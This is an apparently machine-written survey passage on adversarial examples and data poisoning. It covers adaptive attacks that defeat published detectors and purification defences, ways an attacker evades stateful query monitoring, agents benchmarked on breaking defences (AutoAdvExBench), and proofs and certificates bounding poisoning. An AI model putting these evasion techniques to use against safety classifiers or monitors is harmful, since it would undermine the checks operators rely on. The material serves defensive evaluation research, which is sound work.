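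One detector, which used the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger attack that did not account for the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. When the attack was designed with full knowledge of the detector, it evaded detection every time. This required changes to the images that were 34% larger on average than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but people still couldn't see them.

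Carlini and Wagner traced another detector's success to the borders of MNIST images rather than to a basic property of adversarial examples. The detector broke each image down into patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the dataset they explain. Adversarial digits made unusual use of the least important patterns. These consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits, so an attack that changes every pixel slightly makes the patterns stand out. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker on MNIST could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

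The dropout detector was harder to defeat. It caught 95% of the strong attack's examples on CIFAR-10 when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first attacked it directly. Its score depended on the network's output probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude and are therefore hard to optimize with gradient descent. They then built a different loss that defeated the detector. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated its robustness.

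Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The attacker didn't always need full knowledge. For the detector that used inner layers, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on separate halves of the data and attacked one. The resulting adversarial examples also evaded the other copy 84% of the time, or 98% with larger changes.

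### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. For example, the developer of the linear classifier from the previous section, with 1,000 features and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, could round every feature to the nearest 0.1 before calculating the score. A tiny change to a feature would then usually have no effect, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. PGD would have no direction to move in, and the classifier would appear perfectly robust.

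An attacker can ignore the rounding when choosing directions and make the same changes of 0.01 as before. If the feature values are evenly spread, about a tenth of them cross a rounding threshold, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The score rises by about

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1,$$

which is exactly what the attack achieved without the rounding.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalised an earlier method of attacking defences that block gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's output, but calculates gradients using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks them. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation). Some defences run a long optimisation on each input, and gradients passed back through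 all its steps can shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among inputs that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. None of the nine had a proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker given in each paper. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when used on their own. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

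Researchers can look for signs of gradient masking. A white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is probably failing for technical reasons. The same is true of a gradient attack if many small steps do worse than one large step, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the attack missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a different one. A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak.

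By 2020, researchers commonly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more published defences whose original adaptive tests had been too weak. Tests of data filters have the same problem, because an attack can stay within a filter's limits and still use poorly chosen samples.

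### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used one to clean inputs, in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input $x$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. With $\alpha = 0.96$ and pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, while a change of 8/255 of the full range is about 0.06. The noise hides the attacker's change at any single pixel, but a pattern spread over thousands of pixels can survive because random noise mostly cancels out across them. Adding more noise hides more of both the pattern and the picture.

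The DiffPure paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, checked for gradient masking with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack did less damage than AutoAttack, so the paper concluded that masking wasn't a problem. The check was reasonable, but the defence's long random process made both attacks harder. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* later tested diffusion-based defences with up to 200 PGD steps, averaging each gradient over 20 purifications.

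Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the code that earlier studies had used to calculate gradients (*DiffBreak*, NeurIPS 2025). For example, some programs rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, and others left out part of the calculation. The diffusion model is also a neural network, so an attacker with correct gradients can steer it towards producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. Under the usual test, which purifies the final adversarial image once, correcting the gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 62.11% in an earlier study to 48.05%.

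Purifying the image once is also a poor test, because the result depends on the random noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that testing this way underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same input. Suppose each purification of an image has an independent 20% chance of ending in the wrong class. The attacker then has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, since $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$. If the defender purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, there is a 0.6% chance that more than half of the copies are wrong.

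Kassis and colleagues measured both cases on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a similar defence that uses the original input to guide the cleaning. The last column gives results for a different attack, described below, against a majority vote of 128 purifications. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Unaltered images, vote of 10 | Attacked, all 10 purifications correct | Attacked, vote of 10 | Perceptual attack, vote of 128 |
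|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.02 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 3.13 |
| GDMP | 92.19 | 7.03 | 16.80 | 0.39 |

With 256 images, the larger figures have standard errors of two to three points, far too small to explain either defence's poor results. The vote helps, but DiffPure's 39.45% is still well below the 70% or more that the best adversarially trained models reach at the same budget.

For the last column, Kassis and colleagues replaced the limit on each pixel with a limit on a measure of visual similarity. Their attack changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes smooth alterations that the added noise doesn't easily hide. These results aren't comparable with those for a norm budget, and they depend on the similarity measure, whose threshold came from earlier work rather than a new test with people. Adding an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, and DiffPure scored only 0.78%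 with one.

Newer purifiers repeatedly adjust the image to make it more likely under the diffusion model. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines the model's estimates at several noise levels. Its best version against the perceptual attack also uses a learned model of typical adversarial changes. That version classified 90.10% of images correctly under the attack, though each of the three trials used only 64 images. It reached 87.50% under a version of AutoAttack that followed the whole purification process, which would be far above the accuracy of any adversarially trained model.

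They also tested a simpler version of TARO, which scored 88.27% against PGD with approximate gradients but 71.09% against AutoAttack with gradients calculated through every step. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second test used a different attack and only 128 images, but the 17-point drop suggests that poor gradients can make this kind of defence look much stronger than it is. Kassis and colleagues found a more extreme drop in MimicDiffusion, another purifier. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 2.73% when they used correct gradients and gave it ten or more chances to fail. TARO's scores need a similar independent test.

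### Recent detectors and their own adaptive tests

Researchers who propose a detector now usually test it by attacking the detector and the classifier together. *USAD* (2026), *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) all include such a test. The quality of the attack still varies a good deal between papers.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, describe a detector called TRAIT that uses copies of the classifier saved during training. It measures how far each copy's answer differs from the final model's, and looks for an unusual pattern in how these differences change over training. They report that it catches over 97% of adversarial examples across images, text and audio, with a 1% false alarm rate. In their adaptive test on CIFAR-10, the attacker also tried to keep this pattern close to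 that of the original image. Only 3.3% of these attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of the successful examples.

That test used the fast gradient sign method, whose single large step is poorly suited to satisfying two goals at once. It also required the attack to reproduce the original image's pattern, when any pattern that the detector accepts as clean would be enough. A PGD attack aimed directly at the detector's final score would be a much better test.

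The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) has lower scores, but they are better supported. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial examples that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives that label a low probability, the system rejects the image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked both networks at once with 80 steps of PGD and with two other attacks that the verifier hadn't trained on.

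When set to flag 5% of clean images, the verifier detected between 39% and 47% of successful adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255 on three datasets. When set to flag 1%, it detected between 22% and 29%. Four older kinds of detector missed at least 97% when attacked in the same way.

The gain comes almost entirely from adversarial training. Without it, the verifier missed 99.8% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. The paper's more novel idea, using activation patterns to make the training examples harder, improved accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks the original one, so the developer can keep using the more accurate original for predictions. This is consistent with a theorem linking detection to classification, explained in the section on proofs about adversarial examples.

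Like adversarial training, the verifier is also weak outside the training budget. With the change limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 3, it missed about 95% of adversarial examples on two of the three datasets. That limit is large for a CIFAR-10 image, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a norm of only 1.74. A tighter limit might have produced better results.

### False alarms in deployment

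Even a detector that catches most attacks can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms. It flags

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \quad\text{attacks and}\quad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 100{,}000 \quad\text{innocent inputs.}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, and a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each alarm would need about 278 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would need more than 300,000 clean inputs without a single false alarm, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images.

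At its 1% setting, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier would produce the same 100,000 false alarms but catch only 22 to 29 of the 100 attacks. At its 5% setting, it would catch 39 to 47 attacks and flag about 500,000 legitimate inputs.

A much larger share of alarms is real when attacks are common. If a tenth of 10 million inputs were adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent inputs would flag 950,000 attacks and 90,000 innocent inputs, so about 91% of alarms would be real. The consequences of a false alarm also matter. A service that rejects every flagged input turns away 1% of its honest users, whereas one that sends flagged inputs to a slower, more robust model only uses some extra computing time.

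### Stateful detection

A black-box attacker who searches by querying the classifier has to send many slightly different versions of the same input. According to NIST, recent methods need under 1,000 queries, which is few for an attacker, but it is still unusual for a customer to send so many variants of one input. A stateful detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent input, designed so that similar inputs have similar fingerprints. When a new input closely matches many stored ones, the service can refuse to answer or suspend the account.

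The detector detects the attacker's search for an adversarial example, so it can stop an attack before the search succeeds, even if no single input looks suspicious. However, innocent users can trigger it when one person uploads several frames from a video or thousands of people share the same picture. The service must also store and search a large number of fingerprints.

An attacker who knows about the detector can spread the queries over many accounts. If the service allows 50 similar queries per account, 1,000 queries take 20 accounts. Comparing fingerprints across all accounts prevents this, but it makes false alarms from popular pictures more likely. The attacker can also wait until the service deletes old fingerprints, or crop and shift the image between queries so that the fingerprints no longer match. Cropping and shifting make the model's answers harder to interpret, so the attack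 may need more queries.

Transfer attacks avoid stateful detection entirely, because the service may receive only the finished adversarial example. Stateful detection makes attacks that rely on repeated queries harder, but it does not hinder attackers who have a good substitute for the model or a copy of it.

It could still be useful alongside a random defence such as purification, where each resubmission gives the attacker another chance. In their tests, Wang and colleagues assumed that a service would block an attacker after about ten tries, as a login page might. Kassis and colleagues object that spam and phishing filters often have no such limit. They add that even with a limit, the defence can fail by chance on the first try.

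### Breaking defences automatically

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and each new defence may need a different attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. An agent, a language model that can run code and revise its attempts, receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images. It must alter the images within a set limit, usually 8/255, so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

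The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 from a course on evaluating robustness. The course implementations use the same kinds of defence, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. In the version of the paper presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named there for real code, broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones.

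An earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of its 40 failures, it never got the defence running in a form it could attack, and in another nine it couldn't obtain gradients. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Much of the difficulty therefore came from messy code, which offers no protection against an attacker who can get the program to run.

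These scores date from the first half of 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 37% is probably a minimum for what agents can break today. Agents have also begun to improve on human methods of attacking language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Each attempt in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so researchers proposing a new defence could easily afford to have agents attack it before publication. A successful attack would prove that the defence can be broken, since the altered images are easy to check, but a failed one would be weak evidence of robustness because agents often failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

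## Proofs about fabricated training samples

Unlike experiments, proofs cover every attack within a stated limit. Some show that no learning algorithm can tolerate more than a certain share of fabricated samples, and others guarantee that a particular defence can tolerate up to a certain number.

### The malicious-noise bound

The best-known limit comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training sample has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary who knows the data, the learner and the correct rule. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ once the malicious share reaches

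$$\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

To guarantee an error below 5%, the malicious share therefore has to be below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,050 emails labelled "spam", of which 950 are obvious spam, 50 come from sender A and 50 come from sender B. It also trains on 1,050 emails labelled "benign", of which 950 are obviously harmless, 50 come from A and 50 come from B. In the first situation, A is the spammer, and an attacker inserted B's emails labelled as spam and A's emails labelled as benign. In the second, B is the spammer and the attacker did the reverse. The filter can only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess makes it misclassify 5% of the real spam and 5% of the real benign mail. To cause this, the attacker had to insert only 50 of every 1,050 samples, or 4.8%.

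Once the malicious share of the data reaches the limit, collecting more data doesn't help, because the share stays the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many samples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of $e/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ samples when the malicious share is $\Delta$ below the limit, where $d$ measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. Random mistakes do far less harm. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy even when random errors make almost half the labels wrong.

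The bound applies to guarantees that hold for every possible data distribution, so a learner may do much better on a particular dataset. Staying below the limit also doesn't guarantee safety. Kearns and Li show that a rule that disagrees with as few training samples as possible reaches error $e$ if the malicious share is below $e/4$, or 1.25% in this example. But finding such a rule can take an impractical amount of computation, and ordinary training doesn't search for one, which is why Koh and colleagues' attacks could do so much damage with 3% malicious samples.

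A learner that sees samples of only one class can tolerate an even smaller share of fabricated samples. For rules that require a certain combination of $n$ yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li show that the limit is below $e/(n-1)$, where $e$ is the target error. With 100 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is below about 0.05%. This is also a worst case, but it is a reason for caution about detectors that learn only from normal traffic.

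*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) proves that linear classifiers with two or more features aren't robustly learnable even if every inserted sample has its true label. In the proof, the clean data lie on a circle, and the attacker adds samples from a second circle that touches the first only at the target, so the learner can't tell which circle the target belongs to. This setup is unusual because the clean data lie exactly on the decision boundary. If there is a gap between the data and the boundary, the paper provides two robust learners.

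### The minimum budget for a chosen model

Lu and colleagues studied a different limit in their 2023 paper on gradient cancelling. They fixed the clean data and asked how many fabricated samples it takes to make training settle on one particular set of bad parameters $w$. The fabricated samples have to cancel the clean data's gradient $g(D)$, including its component along $w$. In logistic regression, a fabricated sample with margin $t = y\,w^\top x$ contributes

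$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

to that component. This is never below −0.278, a value it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. A sample with a much larger margin already fits the model so well that it has almost no gradient. The number of fabricated samples per clean one, $\varepsilon$, must therefore satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{\langle w, g(D)\rangle}{0.278} \approx 3.6\,\langle w, g(D)\rangle.$$

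If the clean data's component is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 36 fabricated samples for every 100 clean ones. For linear classifiers with two classes, having more fabricated samples than the threshold is also enough if the attacker can use any input values. On a toy dataset of 200 points, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the attacker's budget reached the threshold. Least-squares regression has no such threshold because a single sample's gradient can be arbitrarily large.

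For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. It is also weaker than the paper's figures suggest. The 129% threshold for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 uses the two-class constant, 0.278, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive in practice. The theorem requires a constant of about 1.10 for ten classes, so it rules out only budgets below about 33%.

Even if the threshold is correct, an attacker can greatly reduce accuracy without reaching the chosen parameters, as gradient cancelling did to this network with a 3% budget.

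### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The number of fabricated samples a defence can tolerate may depend on how hard the task is to learn. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify an input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ fabricated samples in a training set of $N$. With 50,000 samples and $n = 1{,}000$, the limit would be on the order of 50. The conjecture does not specify the constant factor and assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them.

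The reasoning resembles Kearns and Li's. Suppose two possible distributions of the data have different correct answers but differ in only a share $\delta$ of their probability. When $\delta$ is small, a learner needs many clean samples, on the order of $1/\delta$, to tell the distributions apart, while an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing only about $\delta N$ of the $N$ training samples.

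Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised tasks. In one, the learner memorises the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 50,000 samples, each input appears about 50 times, so an attacker only has to counteract the target's 50 appearances. The other two tasks are matching groups of inputs to class names and separating classes that follow normal distributions of equal spread.

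If the conjecture is true, developers can make a classifier more resistant to targeted poisoning by finding ways to learn from less data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, argue that the conjecture overestimates how effective indiscriminate attacks are, because fake samples that change one prediction may not affect another.

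### Why exact robustness is hard to compute

A developer might want to know the exact minimum number of wrong training labels that would change a classifier's answer on one particular input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that finding this number is NP-complete for linear classifiers if the training procedure is unknown. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a reasonable time unless a large family of other problems thought to be hard can also be solved quickly.

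Robustness here is the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and assigns the target the class the attacker wants. The proof encodes the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a training sample in the negative class, and each link becomes one in the positive class. The target is placed so that, for every link, the attacker has to change the label of the link or of one of its ends. Changing an end instead of the link never requires more changes, so an attack with the fewest changes gives the smallest set of points.

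Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the data into small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the data plus many copies of the target with the wrong label, then count how many original labels it gets wrong. On a dataset of handwritten 0s and 4s with 1,404 training samples, the upper bound averaged 11 labels and the lower bound 0.03. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, so it guaranteed almost nothing there. It was more useful on the other four, averaging 560 labels out of 11,678 on one of them.

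The upper bound doesn't describe a reliable attack, since ordinary training may not find the classifier that the bound relies on. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that the upper bound identified in the digits dataset, the trained classifier gave the attacker's answer only 17% of the time. The lower bound has a similar weakness because it assumes that the classifier fits every label. Each training error reduces the guarantee by one label.

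Exact answers are much easier to compute when the training procedure is known and simple. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose the labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, for a total of 8. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker should start with the largest. Reversing the 4 brings the total to 0, and then reversing the 3 brings it to −6, so the attacker must change two labels to change the classifier's answer. The method covers certain heavily regularised support vector machines and, through them, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Ordinary networks match that model only approximately.

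### Bounding the loss after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a guarantee for overall accuracy. The defender removes every sample outside a permitted region $F$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker adds $\varepsilon$ samples per clean one. Under two assumptions, the worst possible test loss is at most about

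$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right].$$

Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model can't have a higher total than any other model. The defender can therefore pick any model and assume that the attacker puts every fabricated sample where that model does worst. Suppose the chosen model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and at most 1.5 on anything the filter accepts. If the attacker can add fabricated samples equal to 3% of the clean data, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.065. With the loss that support vector machines use, this also limits the error rate on that data to 6.5%.

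The first assumption is that the model's loss on test data is close to its loss on the clean training data, which requires a large dataset and a suitably regularised model. The second is that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter. The result bounds average performance, so it can't certify any single prediction.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class means for the sphere and slab filters. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the bound on test error was 7% even when the attacker added 30% fabricated samples. The bound for a dog-or-fish dataset was 10%. Kearns and Li's theorem allows a 7% guarantee only when the malicious share is below 6.5%, but it has to hold for any data, and 1s and 7s are easy to separate. The filters helped much less on film reviews, where adding 3% fabricated samples raised the error from 12% to 23%.

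A real defender has to compute the class means from poisoned data. The bound still gave useful protection on both image datasets at budgets of up to 5%. But at 30%, the attacker could shift the filter and raise the error on the digits to 40%.

### Splitting the data among models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies individual predictions without assuming anything about the data. The developer splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes the most common answer. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding a sample can't move any other sample to a different part.

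Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 160 for "dog", 60 for "fish" and 30 for other classes. A fabricated sample reaches only one model. At worst, that model switches from "dog" to "fish", which reduces the margin of 100 votes by two. After 50 such samples the vote is tied at 110 each, and a fixed rule breaks the tie in favour of the class with the lower number. The prediction is therefore certain to survive 50 insertions if "dog" has the lower number, and 49 otherwise. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the certificate covers

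$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. An altered sample counts twice, as one deletion and one insertion, because it may leave one part and enter another. The developer also has to remove all randomness from training, by sorting the samples and fixing the random seeds.

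Finite aggregation improves the certificate by using each sample more than once. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into $kd$ smaller parts and use each part to train $d$ of $kd$ models. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data on average, and each sample still reaches $1/k$ of the models. But the certificate can now account for how those models already vote. Suppose a sample reaches 16 models, of which eight vote for the winner, six for the runner-up and two for other classes. It can reduce the margin by at most 8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 18 votes. The simpler calculation would assume that all 16 models switch from the winner to the runner-up, which would reduce the margin by 32 votes.

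The table gives the certified fraction, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose classification no attack within the budget can change. The budget counts insertions and deletions. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracies and certified fractions are percentages.

| Dataset | Parts, $k$ | Clean accuracy | Budget | Budget as share of training set | Certified, simple partition | Certified, finite aggregation |
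|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.75 | 100 | 0.17% | 92.11 | 92.97 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.75 | 400 | 0.67% | 61.78 | 64.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.15 | 10 | 0.02% | 46.44 | 50.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.15 | 20 | 0.04% | 19.36 | 19.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.84 | 50 | 0.10% | 13.55 | 15.79 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.80 | 10 | 0.03% | 74.15 | 76.26 |

These fractions assume that the attacker can choose different fabricated samples for each test image, up to the full budget each time. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use the same samples against every image, so the guaranteed accuracy is somewhat higher. For a single fabricated sample and 50 parts on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues calculated 68.79% instead of 67.85%. They did this only for a budget of one because larger budgets take too much computation.

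Splitting the data greatly reduces accuracy. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time. The vote raises this to 70%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%, although some of that gap comes from the older network design that the voting models use. More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. With a simple partition, training the 50 CIFAR-10 models takes only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Finite aggregation with $d = 32$ needs 1,600 models and must run all of them on every new input.

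*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round to the vote, in which the models choose between the two leading classes. This improved certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 percentage points, and by 12 to 27 points when combined with a stronger version of the partition defence. In many cases it outperformed earlier methods using 1/32 of the computation.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the individual models learn efficiently enough. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the models stronger image augmentation during training. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the developer could split the data into twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the number of fabricated samples the defence could tolerate. On the traffic signs, the number more than tripled. These gains support the advice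 to use models that learn more efficiently, but they aren't evidence that no better defence exists.

### Certificates for labels and for small image changes

If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can safely use all the images. Levine and Feizi's version for this case learns features from the whole unlabelled dataset and splits up only the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, it was 89.02% accurate and certified at least half of the test images against 392 label changes, or 0.8% of the labels. This is a far better trade-off than in the general case, but the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who also adds or alters images.

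An alternative is to add noise to the labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider a classifier that randomly flips each training label with probability $q$, trains, and repeats this many times to find the most common answer. Changing one label by hand changes the probability of any particular noisy dataset by a factor of at most $(1-q)/q$. If the wrong answer has probability $p_{\text{wrong}}$ before the attack, then in a simple version of the argument its probability after $r$ label changes is at most

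$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{r} p_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The prediction is safe while this stays below one half. With $q = 0.4$ and a wrong-answer probability of one in a million, the prediction is safe against 32 label changes. Lowering $q$ to 0.1 reduces that number to five, but the model trains on much cleaner labels.

Estimating such a small probability by trial would require training millions of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear least-squares classifier. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the probability directly. According to Levine and Feizi, this method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label changes, while their own method certified half against more than twice as many.

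Noise can also protect against clean-label attacks that slightly alter training images. The developer adds random noise to every training image, and the certificate holds as long as the total change across the whole dataset stays within a limit. Levine and Feizi report that the largest such limit in an earlier study was 2 pixels for 13,007 handwritten digits. By comparison, changing every value in 500 CIFAR-10 images by 8/255 is a total $\ell_2$ change of about 39, on a scale where turning one pixel value from black to white counts as 1.

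The noise also makes the images harder to learn from. A denoiser, such as a diffusion model, can clean them before training without invalidating the proof, because it receives only the noisy images and no processing can make two noisy datasets easier to tell apart. The developer has to train the denoiser on data that the attacker can't reach.

### Following every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both replace the ordinary classifier with a group of models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single model. After each training step, it calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have under any permitted attack.

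Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, the step size is 0.1 and the average gradient over 100 clean samples is 0.2. Without an attack, the new value is 0.48. If the attacker can replace one of the samples, and the developer limits each gradient to between −1 and 1, the average can change by at most 0.02, so the new value must lie between 0.478 and 0.482. The next step has to allow for every gradient that any value in that range could produce, and for more fabricated samples. If every parameter value that is still possible after training gives the same answer for an input, the prediction is certified.

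The ranges tend to widen at every step, partly because they include combinations of parameter values that no real attack could produce. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this uncertainty by writing the training run as an optimisation problem with an exact answer. Solving such problems can take exponential time, so this approach is probably limited to small models and short training runs.

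Sosnin and colleagues say their method complements voting. For example, a developer might use it to prove that a fabricated sample can't change a particular model's vote, instead of assuming that it always does.

### Certified budgets and attackers' budgets

On CIFAR-10, the certified budgets are far smaller than those used in most attack experiments. Gradient matching altered 1% of the training set, or 500 images, which counts as 1,000 insertions and deletions. A simple vote among $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ insertions and deletions, so certifying against this attack would take about 2,000 models with 25 training images each. The certificates are large enough to cover feature collision, which needed only one fabricated image when the victim trained just the last layer of a network.

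A prediction without a certificate may still withstand an attack. Lu and colleagues tested a vote among 1,200 models on MNIST against gradient cancelling, with a budget of 0.8%. The attack lowered accuracy by 8.25 points for ordinary logistic regression and by 4.68 points for the vote. Splitting the data also cost the vote some accuracy, but it was still more accurate under attack, at 86.65% compared with 84.10%.

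For a small neural network, the same defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 98.04% to 95.79%, while the defence's vote was 94.65% accurate before the attack and 93.36% after it. A developer who expects only attacks like this one would be better off without the defence, although the undefended network has no guarantee against stronger ones.

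The assumed budget of fake samples may also be too low, since someone who can open ten accounts can often open many more. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi make this objection to all defences that only count samples, and propose using each sample's arrival time.

For example, a developer could train one model on each of the last 50 weeks of data and let the models vote. If 35 vote "spam" and 10 vote "benign", the answer can't change unless an attacker affects at least 13 models. An attack that lasts 11 weeks can affect at most 12, however many samples it adds. The certificate depends on timestamps that the attacker can't forge. It gives no protection against an attacker who adds a few samples every week for a year, which may cost less than a short flood of thousands.

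## Proofs about adversarial examples

How robust a classifier can be depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different advice. If robust learning simply needs more data, developers should collect more, but that won't help if robustness inherently conflicts with accuracy. Most of the proofs concern artificial datasets, because nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs or emails.

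### Predictive patterns that people don't use

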